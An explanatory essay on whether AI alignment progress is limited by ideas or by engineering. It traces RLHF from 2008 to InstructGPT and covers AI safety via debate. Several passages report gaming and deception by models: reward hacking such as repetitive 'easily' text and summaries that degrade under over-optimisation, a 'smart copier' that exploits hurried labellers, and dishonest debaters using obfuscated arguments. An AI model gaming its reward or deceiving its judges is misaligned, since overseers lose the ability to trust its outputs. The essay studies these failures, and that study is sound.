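# Is progress in AI alignment limited by ideas or by engineering execution?

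## What would it mean for ideas or execution to be the limit, and how could one tell?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the underlying concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a machine a purpose had better make certain it is "the purpose which we really desire." It is an open question whether that purpose should be the literal instruction, the intention behind it, or something as broad as the user's interests or human values.

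Researchers also disagree about what holds the work back. Some think the field lacks concepts, because nobody has yet stated a method that would work on a system much more capable than its overseers, so engineers have nothing to build. Others think most of the useful concepts have been around for years and the field is short of engineering, data and computing power. Funders will pay for small groups of theorists if they believe the first view, or for programmers and machines if they believe the second, and they will get very little for their money if they are wrong.

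The systems in question are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. A model with only this training is called a base model. It can continue a recipe or a legal brief in the right style, but it has not been trained to answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study a model.

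The best-known way to turn a base model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to predict which output a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### Progress towards what?

People who argue about progress in alignment do not always mean the same thing by "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort the uses of the word into three ideals. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task its developers want done. Others ask whether the system, in its social setting, creates or worsens undesirable trends. A third group means that a very capable future system does not pursue goals that would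 lead it to take control away from people. These ideals can conflict. For example, reducing a model's tendency to make things up improves its reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes the system more competent without adding any safeguard.

A coarser division of progress into two kinds is enough for the question of ideas and execution. The first is better behaviour in the models people use today, where a developer can see from the outputs whether it has improved. The second is finding methods that would still work for systems whose work people cannot check. Researchers call the search for these methods scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats a standard definition of the term, the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

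A claim that execution is the limit could be right about the chatbots of 2026 and wrong about their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten known kinds of misbehaviour. According to its discussion, the results cover only what public benchmarks and automated auditing tools can measure. They may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Two people could therefore argue about whether execution is the limit without disagreeing, if one is thinking of the chatbots and the other of their successors.

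### Where an idea stops and execution starts

Here, an idea is a new concept, problem statement or method that someone could write down before anyone builds it. Execution is everything needed to make a stated idea work, including engineering, infrastructure, data collection, tuning and compute. Many cases are easy to classify. Learning the reward from human comparisons instead of writing it by hand is an idea. Hiring the people who make the comparisons, writing their guidelines and keeping a long training run from crashing are execution.

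A training trick that makes a known method stable is harder to classify as an idea or as execution, but there is good evidence about one such trick. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The calculation behind each update is reliable only near the program's current behaviour, so a 2015 algorithm called TRPO (trust region policy optimization) caps how far a single update may move that behaviour. Its 2017 successor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), replaced the cap with clipping, which needs less computation and removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than a set ratio. PPO scored better, and most people credited clipping. OpenAI later used PPO for RLHF.

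Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined the standard PPO code and found nine further changes that the original paper barely described or left out. These included rescaling the rewards, clipping extreme observations, choosing different starting weights and lowering the learning rate during training. They then trained PPO and TRPO, each with and without these tricks. On a simulated two-legged walker, the tricks raised PPO's average score from 2,735 to 3,292, a gain of 557 points. Switching between the algorithms, with the tricks in both or neither, changed the score by at most 242. On a simulated humanoid, TRPO with the tricks scored 1,030 and PPO with the tricks scored 806. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) found TRPO consistently ahead of PPO, with or without the tricks, though it averaged over only five runs.

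The tricks are ideas under a literal reading of the definition, since anyone could have written the sentence "Divide each reward by a running standard deviation" in 2015. But one can put any change to a program into words, and if that were enough to make it an idea, hardly any engineering would count as execution.

A better test is whether a competent team, given the original statement of the method, time and compute, would find the technique by trying things. If so, the technique is execution. If the team could keep tuning forever without finding it, because finding it requires stating the problem differently, it is an idea. By this test, reward scaling is execution, while the reward model is an idea, since no amount of tuning will turn a hand-written score into one learned from people's judgements.

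The line between ideas and execution is blurry because it depends on a guess about what a competent team would find, and one team's execution can become another team's idea. Engstrom and colleagues point out that most of the tricks work with any policy gradient algorithm, so the next team can take them from the written record as ideas. The PPO case does show that this record is biased. The paper promoted the concept, but the tricks that produced much of the improvement were in the code, so anyone who writes the history of alignment from paper abstracts will give ideas too much credit.

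The opposite mistake is also possible, because some ideas look worthless until somebody does the work of execution. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes ideas but discusses some cases that complicate its view, including Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. A reader who understood the whole construction could still reasonably have wondered whether it was more than a complicated mess, at least until someone showed how to run a real algorithm on it or proved a theorem about it. The essay also grants that alignment may turn out to be more of an engineering problem than its heuristic suggests.

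### What a binding constraint is

In development economics, a country's "binding constraint" is the problem whose easing would bring the largest direct gain. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments to look for this problem because they can fix only a few of the dozens their countries may have. The binding constraint need not be the problem that looks worst. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing if firms see little worth investing in.

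In research, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given moment. A field could have far too little theory and still gain nothing this year from having more.

How badly one shortage can hold things up depends on how well the other inputs can stand in for the missing one. Economists describe this with a production function, which is a formula that takes amounts of inputs and returns an amount of output. A common choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research in general, with compute and researchers' labour as the inputs. With ideas (I) and execution (E) in their place it reads:

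Y = [a·I^r + (1 − a)·E^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the rate of progress, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other.

As σ falls to zero, the formula approaches Y = min(I, E), so output equals the smaller input. Car bodies and engines work this way, since a spare engine is no use without a body to put it in. At σ = 1, the formula becomes I^a × E^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights, output is the square root of the product of the inputs.

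Suppose, for illustration, that ideas and execution could be measured in units, and that the field had 10 units of ideas and 4 of execution. In the min case, output is 4. Doubling ideas changes nothing, because six units of ideas were already unused, while doubling execution raises output to 8. In the square-root case, output starts at √40, about 6.3, and doubling either input raises it to √80, about 8.9. The table adds two more values of σ, with equal weights throughout.

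| How the inputs combine | Ideas 10, execution 4 | Ideas doubled | Execution doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution (σ = 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Weak substitution (σ = ½) | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 6.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 7 | 12 | 9 |

People who call ideas or engineering *the* bottleneck are usually picturing the top row. In the Cobb-Douglas row, the claim loses most of its meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term elasticity for the percentage by which output changes when one input grows by one per cent. In the top row, the elasticity is 0 for ideas and 1 for execution. In the Cobb-Douglas row, it is one half for each, and the argument ought to be about cost. One extra unit of execution adds about 0.75 to output and one extra unit of ideas about 0.31, so execution is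 the better buy unless a unit of it costs more than roughly two and a half times as much as a unit of ideas.

The row for σ = ½ may be the most realistic of the four. It describes a job with two necessary steps whose times add up, so speeding up one step helps less and less as the other comes to take most of the time. Thinking of a method and then building it looks like that kind of job. Cunningham and colleagues work through a case of exactly this form, in which AI speeds up one part of an algorithm but not another, and progress comes in a spurt and then stalls. With execution fixed at 4, an unlimited supply of ideas would raise output only from 5.7 to 8.

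Looking up an estimate of σ is unlikely to settle the question, because even for AI research as a whole, Whitfill and Wu get about 2.6 from one way of modelling their data and roughly zero from another.

The binding constraint can also change over time. In the min case, once execution grows from 4 to more than 10, ideas become the limit, and adding engineers no longer increases progress, just as adding ideas didn't before. Someone who said "execution" in one year and someone who says "ideas" five years later may therefore both be right.

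### A third candidate

The formula can include more than two inputs. Alignment methods are applied to models and often use them, so they also depend on what the base model can do, which neither alignment theorists nor alignment engineers control. If a model can barely write a coherent paragraph, people comparing two of its answers have little reason to prefer either. If it cannot follow an argument, it cannot usefully take part in a debate.

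Suppose the min case has a third input, base-model capability, set at 3 alongside 10 units of ideas and 4 of execution. Output is then 3, and doubling either ideas or execution leaves it unchanged. A theorist sees that a great deal of engineering has produced no result and infers that a concept is missing, while an engineer sees that the concept was published years ago and infers that nobody has built it properly. Their observations are true, but both inferences are wrong because capability is the constraint. Then somebody trains a better base model for commercial reasons. Capability rises from 3 to 6, output rises to 4, and execution becomes the binding constraint. The engineer will feel vindicated, but the explanation is correct only now and was wrong before the new model.

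Capability also matters as a source of labour. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, AI systems contribute to research alongside human researchers, and the same could happen in alignment. Some developers hope that as models become more dangerous, they will also become better at alignment research, so that the work keeps pace with the risk. This hope assumes that the capability of the available researchers is what limits output. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes that assumption. It argues that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If so, institutional capacity also belongs in the formula, and so may the ability to tell whether a method works.

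Capability plays two distinct roles, since a model might be good enough to be the subject of an experiment but nowhere near good enough to design one.

### What one would expect to see

Economists cannot observe constraints directly either, so they look for their effects. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four signs. The scarce input should have a high price, growth should follow when a country gets more of it, people should be trying to get around the shortage, and the activities that thrive should be those that need little of it. Santos and Hani add that an input is a binding constraint only if it is scarce relative to the inputs it must be combined with, so one cannot diagnose it in isolation.

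Price is probably the least useful of these signs for alignment, since AI companies bid for engineers and chips mainly to build products. The others apply well enough, and the history of research provides some additional signs.

A stock of unused proposals suggests that ideas are not the limit. Scalable oversight seems to be an example. Researchers named the problem in 2016 and have proposed and tested protocols since, yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. But even a hundred proposals would amount to a shortage of ideas if none of them would work. Counting proposals can mislead in the same way as counting years of schooling. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, yet Santos and Hani cite a study of ten developing countries which found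 that in six of them, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help.

Independent rediscovery supports the same conclusion. If several groups arrive at a concept within a year or two of each other, without copying, the concept was probably not hard to find once conditions were right, and one more clever person would not have led to it much sooner.

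Fast uptake is the best sign that progress was limited by a missing idea. If laboratories are using an idea within months of its appearance, the engineers, compute and sufficiently capable models must already have been available. But an idea may also spread fast because it is easy to try, whether or not any important progress depended on it.

Adding engineers or compute comes closest to an experiment. If results arrive sooner after a team doubles in size, execution was the limit, at least for a while; otherwise, something else was. But a larger budget tends to buy chips, engineers, access to better models and new colleagues with their own ideas, all in the same year, so it is hard to tell which of them made the difference.

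The camels-and-hippos test infers the limit from the kinds of work the field produces. If the field is short of execution, it should have many essays, theorems and experiments on toy models, because people can produce these without much engineering. If it is short of ideas, it should have plenty of well-run studies of the same few methods.

One can also ask researchers. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them to estimate, for each of five inputs, how much progress in AI capabilities would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of that input had been available. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. But the estimates were fairly even, and all five inputs seemed to matter a good deal. That looks more like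 the Cobb-Douglas row of the table than the top row.

The survey is weak evidence even about capabilities, and it did not ask about alignment. Far more people than expected answered 0 or 100 per cent, and its authors suspect that some had misunderstood the question. The CES formula supports that suspicion. Halving both inputs halves the output, so halving only one can never reduce output by more than half, and an answer of 100 per cent is inconsistent with every row of the table. The loss from halving an input also does not show whether adding more of it would help. In the min case, with 6 units of ideas and 4 of execution, doubling ideas gains nothing, but halving them reduces output from 4 to 3.

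People most often cite the lag between the first clear proposal of a technique and a convincing demonstration, and between that demonstration and routine use in deployed models. Even a lag of ten years doesn't show by itself that execution was the limit. The technique may have needed engineers, cheaper compute, or a better base model. It may also have needed a second idea to complete the original proposal, in which case the lag is evidence that ideas were the limit. Or there may have been no demand for it yet. Santos and Hani warn that a country may have few skilled workers simply because no firm there has any use for them. Similarly, there would be little demand for a method of controlling chatbots' behaviour before chatbots existed.

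The sample of lags is also biased, because proposals that never succeeded have no lag to measure. Historians date a proposal by looking back from a technique that succeeded, so they can easily mistake a passing remark for a clear statement of the idea. Learning anything from a lag requires finding out what changed shortly before the technique began to work, and whether anyone had tried it earlier with that change already in place.

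## Why did learning from human feedback take more than a decade to reach products?

RLHF's developers published each stage of their work, and one of them later described what had delayed it. The history runs from 2008, when a program learned to play Tetris from a person's approval, to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The central idea was already in print for most of that time, but different shortages delayed the work at different points.

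### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI turned into a product. OpenAI started from GPT-3, its 2020 base model, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

People first write good answers to some thousands of prompts (the text a user types in), and the base model learns to imitate them. The resulting model then produces several answers to each of a new set of prompts, people rank those answers, and the reward model learns from the rankings. In the last stage, PPO trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a very long training run.

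The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. A formula that statisticians have used since 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such numbers into a prediction about which answer a person would choose:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the predicted chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. For every human choice, the training procedure computes −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), which is close to zero if the reward model gave that choice a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. The procedure then adjusts the model to lower the average.

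The reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, and it has seen only the kinds of answers that people compared. The last stage therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R = r(answer) − β · log[p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)]

Here p_start is the probability that the starting model would give this answer, p_new is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the ideal model under this rule makes each answer's probability proportional to p_start × e^(r/β). Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the ideal model gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio rises to about 22,000, so small errors in the reward model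 can have large effects.

When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for positive text without any penalty, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) varied the penalty on models that write summaries, to optimise them by different amounts. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but people liked them less as it increased, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

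### From Tetris to backflips, 2008 to 2017

The learned reward model dates back at least to *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008). A person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict these signals from how each move changed certain features of the board, and then chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the best self-taught program in the comparison cleared 5 at that stage. Some self-taught programs eventually did far better, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

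TAMER used ratings of single moves and did not plan ahead. In 2011 and 2012, several groups worked on learning from comparisons instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues (2012). So by 2012 a reader of the literature could have described the core of RLHF: collect comparisons, fit a reward function to them, and train an agent to maximize that reward.

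In 2012, nobody could yet learn a complicated reward from raw images, and real human feedback looked expensive. Early researchers worked around both limits. Akrour and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen, and they kept to small problems. Wilson and colleagues used simulated human judgements in their experiments.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, removed the first obstacle. From 2013, it could learn to play Atari video games from the screen alone. This advance was an idea, but it came from outside research on human feedback, and more thought about feedback would not have produced it.

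Cost was an obstacle partly because researchers believed human feedback was too expensive to be practical. Paul Christiano, who led much of the later work at OpenAI, published his first post on the approach in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations, and so took little interest in the method's deeper problems. The objection was reasonable, since these systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and no one could pay a person to score all of it. Christiano considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

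The experiment showed that the objection was wrong. Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds. On simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The program beat ordinary training at a driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The networks were tiny by later standards, and the reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 artificial neurons. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labels at the US minimum wage.

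Most of this work was execution, in the sense that a competent team would have found it by trying things. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. One of its cleverer additions, showing people the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, made results worse on some tasks. The simpler choice to collect comparisons throughout training mattered more. When people gave all their comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

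The scepticism perhaps delayed learning from human feedback by a year or two, though the delay is hard to estimate. The reinforcement-learning algorithms in the 2017 paper dated from only 2015 and 2016. During that time, too few people were willing to run a test that required little effort, which is not clearly a problem of either ideas or execution.

### Moving to language, 2017 to 2019

Christiano next wanted to apply the method to language models. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, had not yet been published. It lets a network look back directly at any earlier word. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

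The prototype is useful evidence about what caused the lag. The concept already existed, and one of the people who had made it work on games tried it on text, with poor results. Two years later, a similar method produced good results on some tasks with GPT-2. The obvious difference is the base model. But the prototype was a small effort, and Christiano does not describe how it fell short, so more engineering might have made it work.

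Engineering was part of the delay. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a stronger conviction that language was the domain to study, and in 2018 he started a larger team. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models because GPT-2 was still being developed. Christiano had planned to finish the language project in the first half of 2018 and to prototype a more ambitious method, in which AI systems help people judge, around the end of that year. By his account, both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. The language paper appeared 27 months after the one on games.

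By then, several groups were working along similar lines. Ziegler and colleagues mention that a team led by Florian Böhm independently trained a summarising model in the same year, using a reward learned from human ratings. We would expect this overlap if the idea was easy to reach once language models were good enough.

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In one set of tasks, they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, using human judgements of which of four continuations was best. After training on 5,000 judgements, the model's continuations were preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Training on 20,000 judgements brought no clear improvement.

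Summarising went less well. After 60,000 judgements the model had become, in the paper's words, a "smart copier". Whole copied sentences made up 71 per cent of its output on posts from the forum Reddit and 98 per cent on news articles. The hired labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, yet they slightly preferred the output of a program that copied the first three sentences to the model's. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. When a labeller and an author each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed only about 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing.

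The researchers named data quality as the limiting factor. They had collected human judgements continuously while the model was learning, so they often discovered bad labels only after a run had ended. Data collection, reward modelling and reinforcement learning also depended on one another, so a bug in any of them could break the whole run.

### A misplaced minus sign

One example of a failure of execution is a bug that Ziegler and colleagues introduced while reorganising their code. It reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text people liked least. Normally this would have resulted in gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty term, so the model kept writing natural English.

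The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that labellers should have a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt an assembly line.

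The idea and the formulas were sound, and fixing the problem took no new insight. But someone who saw only the output might have concluded that human feedback was a dangerous way to train a language model, which is why a failed experiment is weak evidence against an idea until someone has checked the code.

### Better labels and better models, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues kept the idea but changed how they carried it out. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers now agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77 per cent of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

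The data set held 64,832 comparisons, hardly more than the year before, and the models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time.

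Better labels probably deserve much of the credit, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model was less than twice the size of the "smart copier", but they cannot be the whole explanation. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a model that imitated human summaries. It copied much less, but only 11 of 30 summaries of Reddit posts were accurate, and it often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. GPT-2 seems to have been bad at paraphrasing, so copying was the most reliable way for it to be accurate. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for doubling the data. Execution and base-model capability both improved between the two papers, and the published results do not fully separate their effects.

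### What InstructGPT needed

Christiano thought the 2020 work had made the method seem ready for production. Others on the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it to GPT-3, which customers could use through OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI lacked suitable prompts at first. People seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions because it was bad at following them. Contractors therefore wrote the first prompts and example answers. OpenAI trained an early version only to imitate these answers and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers using that version wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the final reward models. A research team without customers would have found it hard to collect prompts this way.

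The labelling and training work was ordinary engineering execution. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs and takes much less reading than judging each pair separately. But the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as a group. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable, so they settled for 6 billion. Reinforcement learning also made the language model worse at some standard tests, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in text from its original training data.

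In 85 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. People even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3.

| Work | What learned from people | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2008 | weighted sum of Tetris features | approval signals over three games |
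| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | small networks for robots and Atari | 700 pairs per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million parameters | 5,000 to 60,000 choices among four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | up to 6.7 billion parameters | 64,832 pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | up to 175 billion parameters | rankings for 33,207 prompts |

Between 2019 and 2022, the largest model grew more than 200-fold, but the number of separate judging tasks did not grow. Each ranking did, however, carry more information than a single choice.

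Training on human feedback also took far less computing than training the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report that the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT, learning from demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train the base model.

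A shortage of compute for the final alignment runs therefore cannot explain the delay, at least inside OpenAI. Compute mattered mainly because it was needed to train the base model, which OpenAI would have wanted anyway. An alignment team given 60 units of compute in 2017 would have had no comparable model to use them on.

The success of the 1.3-billion-parameter version suggests that a transformer much smaller than GPT-3 was enough for people to notice a large benefit from RLHF. The necessary capability seems to have arrived between the LSTMs of 2017 and the transformers of 2019 and 2020. After that, execution and the lack of a product look like the main limits.

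### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

Christiano wrote his account in January 2023 to answer critics who thought RLHF research had done harm by speeding up AI development. He argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at that point, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. One commenter found this baffling, because ChatGPT had just become a sensation and, in the commenter's view, RLHF was more or less all that distinguished it from GPT-3.

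Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse with ordinary users, and that it was easy for anyone to try. The public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning against a reward model, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with it. He considered the difference real but modest.

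That comparison is weaker than it looks because text-davinci-002 also depended on human feedback. Another commenter explained that it had learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The two models may also have learned from different data. One user reported that ChatGPT was far better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, while another found it about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

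The critic later brought up Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in early 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic thought the result was commercially unviable. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones. If so, average scores would understate its value to a company worried about embarrassment.

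The InstructGPT results count somewhat against Christiano's "nearly as well". People preferred the full InstructGPT to the version trained only on demonstrations about 73 per cent of the time. But the full version had learned from much more human data, and nobody had put the same effort into collecting more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to make that comparison for summaries but could not afford it. Outsiders could not settle the matter. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that reward models were often called central to performance, yet there was very little information about how developers trained or evaluated them.

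The two sides did come closer to agreeing on how much AI investment ChatGPT had added. The critic had put it at the equivalent of $10 billion, which Christiano called unreasonable. Once it was clear that the critic was counting a worldwide total of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano was probably happy to agree.

They still disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived anyway. The critic said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other leading laboratory to have built an RLHF pipeline by the time of ChatGPT. Christiano answered that others would have built one once it mattered commercially, and that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done this or something equally good. The method had been public since 2017, so if the critic was right about this, the other laboratories seem to have lacked practical experience or interest rather than the idea.

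### RLHF's place in training in 2026

At the start of 2026, RLHF was one component of what developers call post-training, which is everything they do to a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as the tool most associated with rapid progress in post-training, but only one of several ways to learn from preferences. Developers can also have AI systems make some of the judgements instead of people, or use direct alignment algorithms, which grew out of a method called DPO (direct preference optimization). These algorithms adjust the language model directly on the compared answers, so they need no separate reward model.

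## Why is debate still experimental eight years after it was proposed?

RLHF works only where people can tell which of two outputs is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions where people can't make that comparison. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the faults in the other's case. A judge who can't answer the original question may still be able to settle the smaller point that decides the debate.

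### The 2018 proposal

Both systems see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks one winner, the system that gave the most true and useful information. A developer would train a model by having it play this game against itself many times and rewarding the wins. After training, the model could answer questions without a debate.

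In the paper's example, a judge is choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears everything relevant to the choice. Alice and Bob follow one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, and if both always pick their best reply, how that line ends is evidence about the whole tree. The paper states openly that the scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which is an assumption.

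Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, gives a reason to think a weak judge could be enough. Suppose the judge can run only quick calculations, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. With an AI proposing solutions for it to check, the judge can answer those in NP, which include many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Adding a second AI that looks for objections extends the range of questions the judge can answer, and each extra round extends it again. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question and both AIs debate perfectly, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

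For example, suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob objects, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. A range of 2^100 numbers, which no computer could go through one by one, would take a hundred splits.

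Bob can play this way only if he knows the correct count for every part of the range. The theory assumes he can, because it doesn't limit the debaters' computing power. Irving and his co-authors called the argument an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, because the dialogue programs of 2018 were too far below human level to debate in ordinary language. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels chosen at random from the digit, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time, and with four pixels 48.2 per cent. In the debate game, two players saw the whole picture, committed to different digits and took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The player defending the right digit won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels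 and 85.2 per cent with four. When the liar did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

The results are good, but neither player was trained. A search program chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge. The players also could not lie about a pixel, unlike debaters using words, who can lie about almost anything.

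### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes what happened in 2020 when people debated the answers to physics problems in words. Dishonest debaters at first relied on familiar tricks, and the researchers found rules to counter them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement early on and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which would not know how the debate had gone since.

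"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (2020) reported no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step is wrong, but neither knows which one.

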